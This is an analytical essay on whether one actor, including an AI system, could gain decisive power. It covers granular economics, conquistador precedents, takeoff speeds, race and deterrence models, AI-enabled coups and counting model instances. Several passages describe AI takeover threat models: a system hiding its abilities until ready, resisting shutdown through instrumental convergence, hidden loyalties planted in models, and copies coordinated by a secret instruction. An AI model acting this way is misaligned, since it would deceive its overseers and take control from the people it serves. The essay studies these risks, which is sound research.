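A company with no formal authority over the economy can still be so large that its good or bad year shows up in national output. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), Xavier Gabaix argued that the fortunes of individual firms don't cancel out when firms are very unequal in size, although economists had usually assumed they did. This is called the *granular hypothesis* because it treats firms as the grains that make up the economy, some of them very large.

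Suppose that each firm's output grows or shrinks at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If firm $i$ produces a share $s_i$ of total output, the standard deviation of total growth is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

With $N$ equal firms, every share is $1/N$ and the formula gives $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, the usual rate at which independent shocks cancel out. Real firm sizes are closer to *Zipf's law*, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. The largest firm's share is then 1 divided by $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N$, a sum that is roughly $\ln N + 0.58$. The squares $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ add up to no more than 1.645, whose square root is 1.28. So for large $N$,

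$$\sigma_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{1.28\,\sigma}{\ln N + 0.58}.$$

The logarithm grows extremely slowly. The table shows the volatility of the whole economy if each firm's own volatility is 12 per cent.

| Number of firms | Equal sizes | Zipf sizes | Largest firm's share under Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012% | 1.1% | 7% |

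If an economy had a million firms of equal size, their individual luck would not show up in national statistics. If their sizes follow Zipf's law, that luck causes swings in national output of about 1 per cent, comparable to a mild business cycle. The largest 100 firms account for about 99 per cent of the variance in national output, although the other 999,900 produce nearly two thirds of that output.

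To test the idea, Gabaix calculated the growth in sales per worker at each of the 100 largest American firms. He subtracted the group's average, to remove shocks that hit every firm, and weighted what remained by each firm's sales relative to GDP. The result accounted for about a third of the variation in US output growth.

Subtracting an average removes common shocks only if they hit all large firms equally. A rise in the oil price hurts airlines more than software companies, so part of its effect would look like bad luck at particular airlines. When the economist Andrea Stella (2015) estimated the common shocks with a statistical model instead, firm-specific shocks explained little of the fluctuation in US GDP. Large firms also tend to grow more steadily than small ones, partly because their different lines of business offset one another, which weakens the effect in the table. However,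 di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean (2014) used data on all French firms and found that firm-specific shocks mattered about as much for total sales as shocks common to a sector or the country. Much of the effect came through links between firms, just as a large trader in a currency attack has its effect largely through small traders.

It is fairly safe to say that the biggest firms aren't negligible, which was Aumann's point about General Motors, but their exact importance is still disputed. None of this makes them decisive. In the economy with a million firms, total output rises by 0.8 per cent if the largest firm has an unusually good year and grows 12 points more than normal. That is a remarkable effect for a single firm, but an ordinary recession has a larger one.

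### Small forces that took over large societies

Conquerors are a closer parallel to an AI system that seizes power than leaders or large firms are, because they come from outside the society they influence rather than already holding a place in it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, draws this parallel to argue that an actor can take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. If that much power were necessary, an AI system would have to begin with the resources of a great power or grow far faster than the rest of the world.

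Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade. Their technical advantages were limited. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour and horses had mattered more to Cortés than guns, though he gave his exact ranking only a 20 per cent chance of being right. He stresses that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. By the time he gave the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he had read more history without changing his overall view.

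The most obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population during the war, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, many historians think that an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso, so it can't have been essential. But Afonso took ports and fortresses and never ruled India, Persia or China. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. His career shows that a small force can control much of a trading network, but it provides little evidence about whether 500 men could have brought down an empire of millions without an epidemic.

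By the siege of Tenochtitlan, the great majority of Cortés's army were Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accepts this and sees it as part of the danger, because an actor that can recruit others doesn't need much strength of its own. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting, and for them the Spaniards were a useful addition to an existing war. Seen this way, Cortés looks like Penrose's small bloc, which decides an election because everyone else is almost evenly split. This is hard to judge because much of the written record comes from the Spaniards. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in a student history journal, that they presented the conquest as a just war.

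Even so, Spain, rather than its allies, ruled Mexico for three centuries, with the help of reinforcements and further epidemics. A newcomer who starts as one partner in a coalition can end up controlling it, which is probably the most useful point in Kokotajlo's argument.

Pizarro also benefited from how the Inca state worked. He arrived just as Atahualpa was winning the civil war, when many people had reason to want the victor gone. Inca officials kept obeying Atahualpa for months while he was a prisoner, so whoever held him had some control over the empire. The Maya had many separate states and no emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. As with autocrats and democrats, how a society made decisions affected how much a single actor could do to it.

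The three cases are also famous because they succeeded. In 1517 Maya fighters drove Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition out of Yucatán, and he died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. If 30 such expeditions had set out, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, three could be expected to succeed. Estimating the real odds would require a list of every comparable attempt, including forgotten ones.

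Selection weakens the claim that a small, well-organised force is likely to win, but not the claim that it can. Kokotajlo needs only the second claim to refute the view that a takeover requires more power than everyone else combined, and he seems to be right on this point. How worried to be also depends on the odds, although even a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing control would be alarming.

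Cortés himself was also probably not the decisive actor. Spaniards in Cuba had already sent expeditions to the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and if he had drowned on the way, somebody else would probably have followed, as Engels argued about Napoleon. The arrival of Europeans and their diseases may have been enough to bring down the Aztec empire, with the choice of commander mainly affecting when and how it fell.

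### Actors that can be copied or that exceed human skill

The estimate of 1.5 points of growth is based on people who have led countries, and the data don't justify extending it to an actor ten standard deviations above the average. Such an actor might find options no leader has considered, or it might run into limits that skill can't remove, such as the time it takes to build a power station.

Every ruler in these studies also depended on other people. An autocrat needs officers, tax collectors and police, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. Cortés had to bargain with the Tlaxcalans because he couldn't produce more soldiers. An AI system that could run more copies of itself might fill many of these posts without needing anyone's agreement. Parliaments and courts constrain leaders partly because leaders need the cooperation of people about as capable as themselves, so the evidence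 that institutions can constrain human rulers may not apply to such a system.

Human rule also ends. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 5.5 per cent of autocrats left office in an average year, compared with 27 per cent of democratic leaders. Mao held power for 27 years, and China changed course soon after he died. Copied software doesn't have to stop when one machine fails. An AI system might therefore never face the kind of chance event that would end its rule, which allowed Jones and Olken to measure the effect of human leaders and has often given countries a new start.

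In other ways, the conquest cases seem to overstate the danger from AI. The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans and had no time to study them, whereas AI developers build their systems, test them before release and control the electricity and chips they run on. The value of these advantages depends on whether people notice a problem in time and are still willing and able to switch the system off.

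## Whether one AI system could get far enough ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage so suddenly that people might not have the chance to switch off a dangerous system before it became too capable to stop. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarises his argument, which needs four premises. AI capability has to grow quickly at some point, and one project has to be ahead of the others by longer than this growth takes. That project's capability has to give it power over the rest of the world, and whoever or whatever controls that power has to want to use it.

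The four premises aren't independent, so the chance that all of them are true can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities, which would give about 13 per cent if each were 60 per cent likely. The faster AI improves, the shorter the lead a project needs, so evidence that AI is improving quickly also makes it more likely that some project's lead will be long enough.

### How quickly AI could improve

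Bostrom models the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort put into improving the system}}{\text{difficulty of improving it further}}.$$

At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort to improve the system. After a point that Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. He also expects improvements to become easier. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post in Grace's series, sets out this reasoning, although Grace doesn't think it works.

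Suppose that after the crossover, effort is proportional to capability. If the difficulty of AI research stays the same, capability grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long. If difficulty rises in proportion to capability, it cancels out the added effort, and the system improves by the same amount each month. If difficulty falls as capability rises, each doubling takes less time than the last. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how difficulty will change.

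The move from minor to overwhelming influence is called *takeoff*. As AI Impacts reports, Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* reviews several objections. The economist Robin Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that AI progress may stall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, which might also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people.

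Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI could transform the economy but expects the change to be gradual. His main prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening. Christiano reasons that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

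Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden takeoff, replies that economic statistics might show nothing unusual beforehand, because regulators can keep a useful product off the market for years and an AI system might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. He also points out that the number of neurons grew roughly fourfold both from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it left easy improvements unmade, while AI companies are always looking for useful improvements.

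Christiano's answer considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. It weakens the point about statistics less, because companies can also use a new system internally for months before it affects anyone else's output.

Recent measurements suggest that AI capabilities are growing fast, but do not yet establish that this growth is continuously accelerating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites METR's early estimate that this length doubles every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. This one change of pace could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single step to a steeper exponential trend. Most of the tasks are also in software, where a computer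 can check the result, so progress may be slower in other kinds of work.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow exactly the same path, with one of them $L$ months behind the other. If capability doubles every $d$ months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

A project with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. This ratio stays the same as long as both projects keep growing at the same rate. If being twice as capable isn't enough to dominate a rival at the beginning, it won't be enough five years later either, unless the growth rate changes.

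Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability is then proportional to $1/(T-t)$, where $t$ is the present date and $T$ is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. The follower reaches its own $T$ later by $L$ months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$\frac{T-t+L}{T-t} = 1+\frac{L}{T-t}.$$

The table applies this to a lead of four months.

| Months until the leader reaches $T$ | Months until the follower does | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
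|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 11 |

The follower is always exactly four months behind, but a four-month lag comes to matter far more. An observer comparing the two projects three years before $T$ would reasonably conclude that they were almost equal.

No real system can become infinitely capable, so growth must slow before $T$. Suppose that both projects face the same upper limit, which the leader reaches 0.4 months before $T$. At that point the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower, but it stops improving while the follower catches up. The leader is 6 times as capable after two months and 3.5 times as capable after three, and the two are level after four. Under these assumptions, a temporary lead matters only if the leader uses it to do something lasting, such as disabling the rival project.

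A leader's advantage could also grow for a time and then level off. In an exchange published with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. Suppose capability had been doubling every four months and the leader automates its research four months before the follower. In those four months the leader doubles its capability three to five times, while the follower doubles its own once. The leader's advantage rises from a factor of 2 to between 8 and 32, and stays there once the follower has automated its research too. MacAskill also puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20 per cent.

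Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applied similar reasoning to national economies in its 2025 work on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output stay fixed. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country with a head start can take a growing share without attacking anyone. In a world of two countries, the leader produces 67 per cent of total output when its economy is twice the size of the other's, and 92 per cent when it is 11 times the size. To outgrow the rest, the leader has to keep its technology to itself and find enough energy, land and raw materials at home or through trade.

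### Staying ahead when growth is gradual

New technologies usually spread before one small group can dominate the world with them. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano explains that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless its technological lead is enormous. The group usually gains more by selling the technology, because it can't use the technology on a large scale alone. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

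Budgets are much larger now. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024. By Christiano's calculation, a single project that controlled 100 billion dollars would need a jump of about 100 times instead of 10,000 times. That is still a huge jump, but the accelerating growth described above could produce it.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of gradual AI progress for the sake of argument and still put the chance of one project gaining such an advantage at 30 per cent or more. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Germany's forces of 1939, for example, would have had an immense advantage over the armies of 1910. If AI makes history move 10 to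 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of three years to about four months should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could build up such a lead without out-innovating everyone else. In the model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries. Suppose a leading project makes 12 discoveries a month and publishes none, while nine others each make 10 and publish all of them. Each of the nine can then use 90 new discoveries a month, and the leader can use 102. The leader always knows the most, even though it does less than an eighth of the world's research.

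With the same numbers, secrecy builds up a lead slowly. After a year, the leader has 144 secret discoveries. The others make 90 a month between them, so they are 1.6 months behind. The leader would have to keep everything secret for 27 months to get 3.6 months ahead, the shortest lead Kokotajlo thought might be enough. If everyone's research became ten times faster, the gap in discoveries would grow ten times faster, but the gap in months would not. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw, and he published a revised version.

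Leaks and theft could also shrink a leader's advantage. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because people and institutions will still work at roughly their present pace. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. But a country that stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and obtain fissile material, while a commenter on Grace's post observes that stealing an AI might take only some thumb drives. A thief with a finished model and enough chips to run it could wipe out most of the leader's advantage in a day.

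The other nine projects could also agree to share their discoveries with one another and not with the leader. They would then have 90 discoveries a month, compared with the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be harder to organise than trade embargoes, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also points out that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many governments and companies would face disagreements that a single AI system, or a single company, might not.

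### How close the leading developers are

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom found that leading projects in earlier technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. The gaps between AI developers look short by this standard. In October 2025 Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the best models anybody could download were on average about three months behind the best models overall. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, a three-month gap would be a factor of about 2, though the two organisations measure different things. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also overtaken one another several times since 2023. This is evidence against the premise that one project has a long lead, at least for now.

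An early Anthropic fundraising document, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By October 2026, no company had visibly left all the others behind. But the prediction was about what happens after AI takes over much of AI research, and when growth is accelerating, two projects can be nearly level shortly before one pulls away.

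Public comparisons may also miss the most important leads. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and a company hoping to get far ahead would have good reason to delay or forgo a release. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies "going quiet" at this stage. Two developers could release equally good models on the same day while one of them was using a much better system internally.

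Computing power is more unequal between countries. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15 per cent, measured by the performance of their large clusters of chips. This five-to-one advantage could prolong an American lead, because more chips allow more experiments. It could also increase the power that a lead would bring, because a capable system with five times as many chips can run about five times as many copies. But several rival companies share the American total, so the ratio is better evidence of a possible American advantage than of any one project's.

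### From capability to power

Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. Its supporters expect advanced AI to produce new weapons of mass destruction, vast swarms of drones, missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that could prevent an enemy from retaliating. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.

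The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this step in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that society can limit an AI system's power even as its capability grows. A highly capable system can't do very much without money, access to laboratories or authority over people. Organisations also take years to change how they work, which gives people time to decide what to let AI control.

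The best reply is that people may hand over this access themselves. A company that lets an AI system run its factories or manage its money may outcompete one that doesn't, so competition could remove the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A system might also take access without permission. The intruders at Bremanger opened the dam's gate without any authority over it, and language models can already change people's minds better than expert human persuaders can. Capability doesn't turn into power by itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the limits on an AI system's power are partly a matter of policy, and companies have reasons to loosen them.

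How long the conversion takes matters as much as whether it is possible. A cyberattack might take days, but building thousands of missile interceptors would require factories and materials and probably take years, even with excellent designs. In the example where both projects reach the same upper limit, the leader has only four months before its rival catches up, so an advantage that depends on new factories would come too late. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, persuasion or biological attacks than for conventional military conquest.

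The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. A commenter on Grace's post suggests that it could have attacked Soviet cities and dominated the world. Another replies that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group inside it could easily have done so alone, because many people would have had to cooperate.

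Grace raises the related possibility that all the copies of an AI system could together be more capable than humanity and still have no decisive advantage, if different owners use them for different purposes. If a company sells its model to thousands of organisations, the model may do most of the world's work without giving the company control of the world. This is what usually happens when a technology succeeds, and AI would be an exception only if the copies pursued a common aim against their owners' wishes.

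In the comments on the same post, one reader objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole world, because it could steal what it needed or aim only to outmatch the world's armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a company that became extremely rich was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He thought a company was more likely to get far ahead through a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01 per cent of all resources could have 90 per cent of what mattered.

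### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The argument also depends on the system having a motive. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that very different goals often lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. A system whose goal is to count blades of grass could use more computers and would have a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. Brundage explains that Bostrom combined the two ideas to argue that a superintelligence could be catastrophic by default, even if nobody had designed it to be hostile.

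Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that not every capable AI must seek power or resist being switched off, because whether seeking resources is useful to a system depends on its goals and the constraints around it. A system might have goals it can achieve with few resources, or it might judge that an attempt to take control would fail.

Human leaders have often declined to press an advantage, as the United States did after 1945. Bostrom expected an AI system to be more willing to act than a human group. People worry about betrayal by their colleagues, and most would refuse to gamble everything on an even chance of ruling the world. An AI that valued every additional star or planet might accept that gamble. The comparison is plausible for a system with unlimited goals, but it gives little evidence of how likely developers are to build one.

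A benevolent system could also have a motive to stay in control. One reader in Grace's discussion notes that a system whose only goal was to prevent murder, or to stop anybody from destroying society, could do so more easily if it kept ultimate control. Kokotajlo imagines that a human project with a well-behaved AI might instead decline to take over and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, though the choice would still be the project's.

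### Why rivals might race towards a shared disaster

So far the other projects have continued along their own paths, but they would probably react if one project seemed likely to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner gets nearly everything and an accident would harm both sides equally. Tan finds that even a very large danger doesn't make everybody cautious, because a player suffers the disaster whether it or its rival causes it.

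A simplified example shows why. Suppose that deploying a powerful AI system costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100 to the side that deploys first and nothing to the other side. Failure costs each side 1,000. The side that goes first can expect

$$0.5\times100 - 0.5\times1{,}000 - 10 = -460.$$

The side that lets its rival go first can expect $-0.5\times1{,}000 = -500$, which is 40 worse than going first. If failure means a loss of 10,000 instead, going first yields −4,960 and going second yields −5,000, so the difference is still 40. The size of the disaster therefore has no effect on the choice between going first and going second, even though both sides would be far better off if nobody deployed, which would leave each of them at zero.

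This result depends on each side expecting the other to deploy regardless of what it does itself. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the decision before the race has begun. If each side expects the other to hold back, it compares −460 with zero and holds back as well. Restraint is then stable whenever the expected harm is greater than the gain from being first, which is more likely when the potential disaster is larger. The same payoffs can therefore lead to either a race or mutual restraint, depending on what each side believes about the other. Credible inspections and promises are valuable because they can change those beliefs.

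The result also depends on the two projects being equally dangerous. If the rival's chance of failure is 45 per cent instead of 50, letting the rival go first is worth −450, which is better than −460. So a small difference in safety can end the race, and the larger the possible disaster, the smaller the difference needed. But each side may believe that its own project is safer. A side that estimates its own risk at 20 per cent and its rival's at 50 compares −130 with −500 and becomes even more eager to win.

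Tan proposes two remedies. One is to share the prize, so that losing the race is less bad. In the first example, if the loser receives more than 40 of the 100, each side would rather be second. The other is to make the side that deploys pay for the harm it causes. In Tan's full model, this liability must reach twice the harm to one player, because two players suffer it. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still discourage reckless deployment, because the same failures can also cause smaller disasters that courts and companies survive. Both remedies need an authority that both sides obey, which is easier to find for two companies in one country than for two great powers.

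### Sabotage and deterrence

A government that thought it was losing might attack the leading project instead of trying to overtake it. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor AI projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. He thought they could easily watch very large projects but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. Present methods need enormous data centres, so the leading projects are easy to find.

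In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that each can threaten to sabotage the other's project if it gets too close. Their actions could escalate from spying and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a later defence of the proposal, says that a controlled superintelligence might give its owner a "strategic monopoly on power". It also accepts that states can't reliably deter terrorists and other non-state groups, so it recommends keeping large amounts of computing power away from those groups.

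Deterrence would help to keep any one project from getting far ahead, but each side has to know when the other has crossed the threshold for a response. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a research project that has just automated its own work may look unchanged from outside, even in its electricity use. In the example of accelerating growth, a four-month lead grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 11 in 3.6 months. A rival that waits for clear evidence may have only a few weeks left to act, while one that strikes early may start a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

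The threat also has to be believable. A country with nuclear weapons might retaliate for the bombing of its data centres, so its rivals may doubt that anyone would carry out such an attack. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, but it may delay a project by only a few months and would encourage the project's owners to hide or scatter their computers. A crisis over AI could also be less stable than one under mutual assured destruction, where neither side can protect itself by striking first, because each side may hope that a successful early strike will leave it ahead.

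Deterrence could still work. Delay helps if governments use the time to agree on inspections, and even an uncertain threat gives the leader a reason to reassure its rivals. But the proposal relies on governments recognising the danger before they are certain of it, and an AI system trying to gain power for itself would have good reason to keep them uncertain.

### When people seize power through an AI

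A person, company or state could also gain a decisive advantage by controlling an AI system. Amadori and colleagues explain that supporters of the dominance doctrine assume the system's operators will keep it under control. Those who fear human extinction often agree with supporters about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but expect the operators to lose control. The two groups can therefore expect the same progress in AI but disagree about who the decisive actor would be.

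*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people could use AI to take over a country. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody inside a company could build hidden loyalties into a model that the government later uses. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In each case, the people seizing power would only have to overpower the institutions of their own country, which is much easier than getting ahead of the whole world.

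Segal warns that companies that achieved superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, but governments currently have strong means of controlling AI companies. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the American military was using its model in operations in Iran. The episode shows that a leading developer isn't free to act as it likes. It also shows how much a government may want to control the same technology, which is another risk if the checks on that government are weak.

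It can be unclear whether an AI is acting for itself or for people. In a comment on Grace's post, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. That faction would think it was using the AI, much as the Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés. If the AI ended up in charge, it would be hard to say when the faction had stopped making the decisions.

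The two dangers also call for different safeguards. Training a model to reliably follow its owner's instructions makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an owner who wants to seize power. A model that refused to take part in a coup would protect against such an owner, if nobody could remove the refusal. But the model would have to judge for itself which orders were illegitimate, and if it judged badly, it might also refuse orders from a lawful government.

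## Whether many copies of one AI model count as one actor

A company that sells an AI model usually runs it as many *instances*, separate copies each with its own task and context. Two instances may work for opposite sides, as when one helps a tenant negotiate a lower rent and another helps the landlord refuse. So it isn't obvious whether the copies should count as one actor or many.

### What "one system" can mean

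"One AI system" can mean the *weights* (the numbers that training produces and all copies share), a single instance, a group of instances that work together, or the company that runs them. These differ greatly in what they can do. Weights do nothing until a computer runs them. A single instance can do roughly what one very fast worker can. The company can change how every instance behaves with one update, even if the instances have never exchanged messages.

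Philosophers have suggested other boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six, including the lineage of successive versions, the character that users recognise from one conversation to the next, and the model together with the software around it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of the model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes to count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that standard, a tenant's instance and a landlord's instance are two agents, while seventeen instances with the same aims and information might be one. Copying makes the count harder because a developer can copy only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or an entire conversation so far. In the last case, the copies start from the same point and diverge as they receive different messages. Observers also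 have to infer an AI's beliefs and desires from its behaviour, because nobody can yet read them reliably from the weights.

Four features help in judging whether a group could settle a social outcome: whether its members want the same result, whether they tend to make the same choices, whether they can exchange information, and whether someone can direct them all.

| Group | Shared goal | Correlated choices | Communication | Common command |
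|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat buyers after a bad harvest | No | Yes | Little | No |
| A disciplined army | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of a model that negotiate for rival customers | No | Yes | Only as opponents | Only through the developer |
| Copies of a model that work on one project for one owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A group can lack one of these and still act as a single actor. For example, a resistance movement without a central command may be able to plan with just a common goal and a few messages. The copies in the third row are many actors in their daily work, but they could become one if the developer, or someone who had stolen access, gave them all the same secret instruction.

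### How many independent agents a correlated group is worth

Correlation is the easiest of these features to measure. Suppose that $N$ agents each give an answer, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each answer has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $r$. The variance of their average adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, then divides by $N^2$:

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)r\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

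The average of $n$ fully independent agents has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent agents*:

$$n=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula, because interviewing ten members of one family reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers.

| Number of agents | $r=0$ | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
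| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

A million instances with a correlation of $r = 0.01$ vary like about 100 independent agents. As the group grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches $1/r$, so extra copies soon add almost nothing to it.

If a million independent voters each say yes half the time, the yes share has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of votes, the standard deviation rises to 5 points. This is the same electorate as in the earlier voting example, where the voters' common lean was uncertain by 5 points, because a shared, unpredictable lean is equivalent to a small correlation between every pair.

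### Why a bloc isn't necessarily a strategist

If the chargers of a million electric cars all ran the same software and started at midnight, their effective number would be close to one, and together they could overload the power grid. But the grid operator could keep a spare power station ready or ask the manufacturer to stagger the starting times. The chargers would not detect this response or look for another way to cause a blackout, so their power would last only until somebody responded to it.

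Penrose's small bloc decided so many votes because its members always voted the same way. If they had an aim, they could use that power to achieve it. A group whose choices are only correlated may swing towards either side, depending on what its members have in common. To pursue an outcome against resistance, its members also need an aim and a way to adjust their actions to what others do.

A group of skilled strategists may show no positive correlation. If one burglar distracts the guard whenever the other opens the safe, they are doing opposite things as part of one plan. With a correlation of −0.5, the formula counts two burglars as four independent agents. It measures how much a group's average varies, so it can miss a team that divides up its work.

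### How similar models' answers are

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly a single model's repeated ratings correlate. Seven models each judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with the correct ones, rating each answer ten times with some randomness in word choice. On the balanced part of the test, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models were fairly small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

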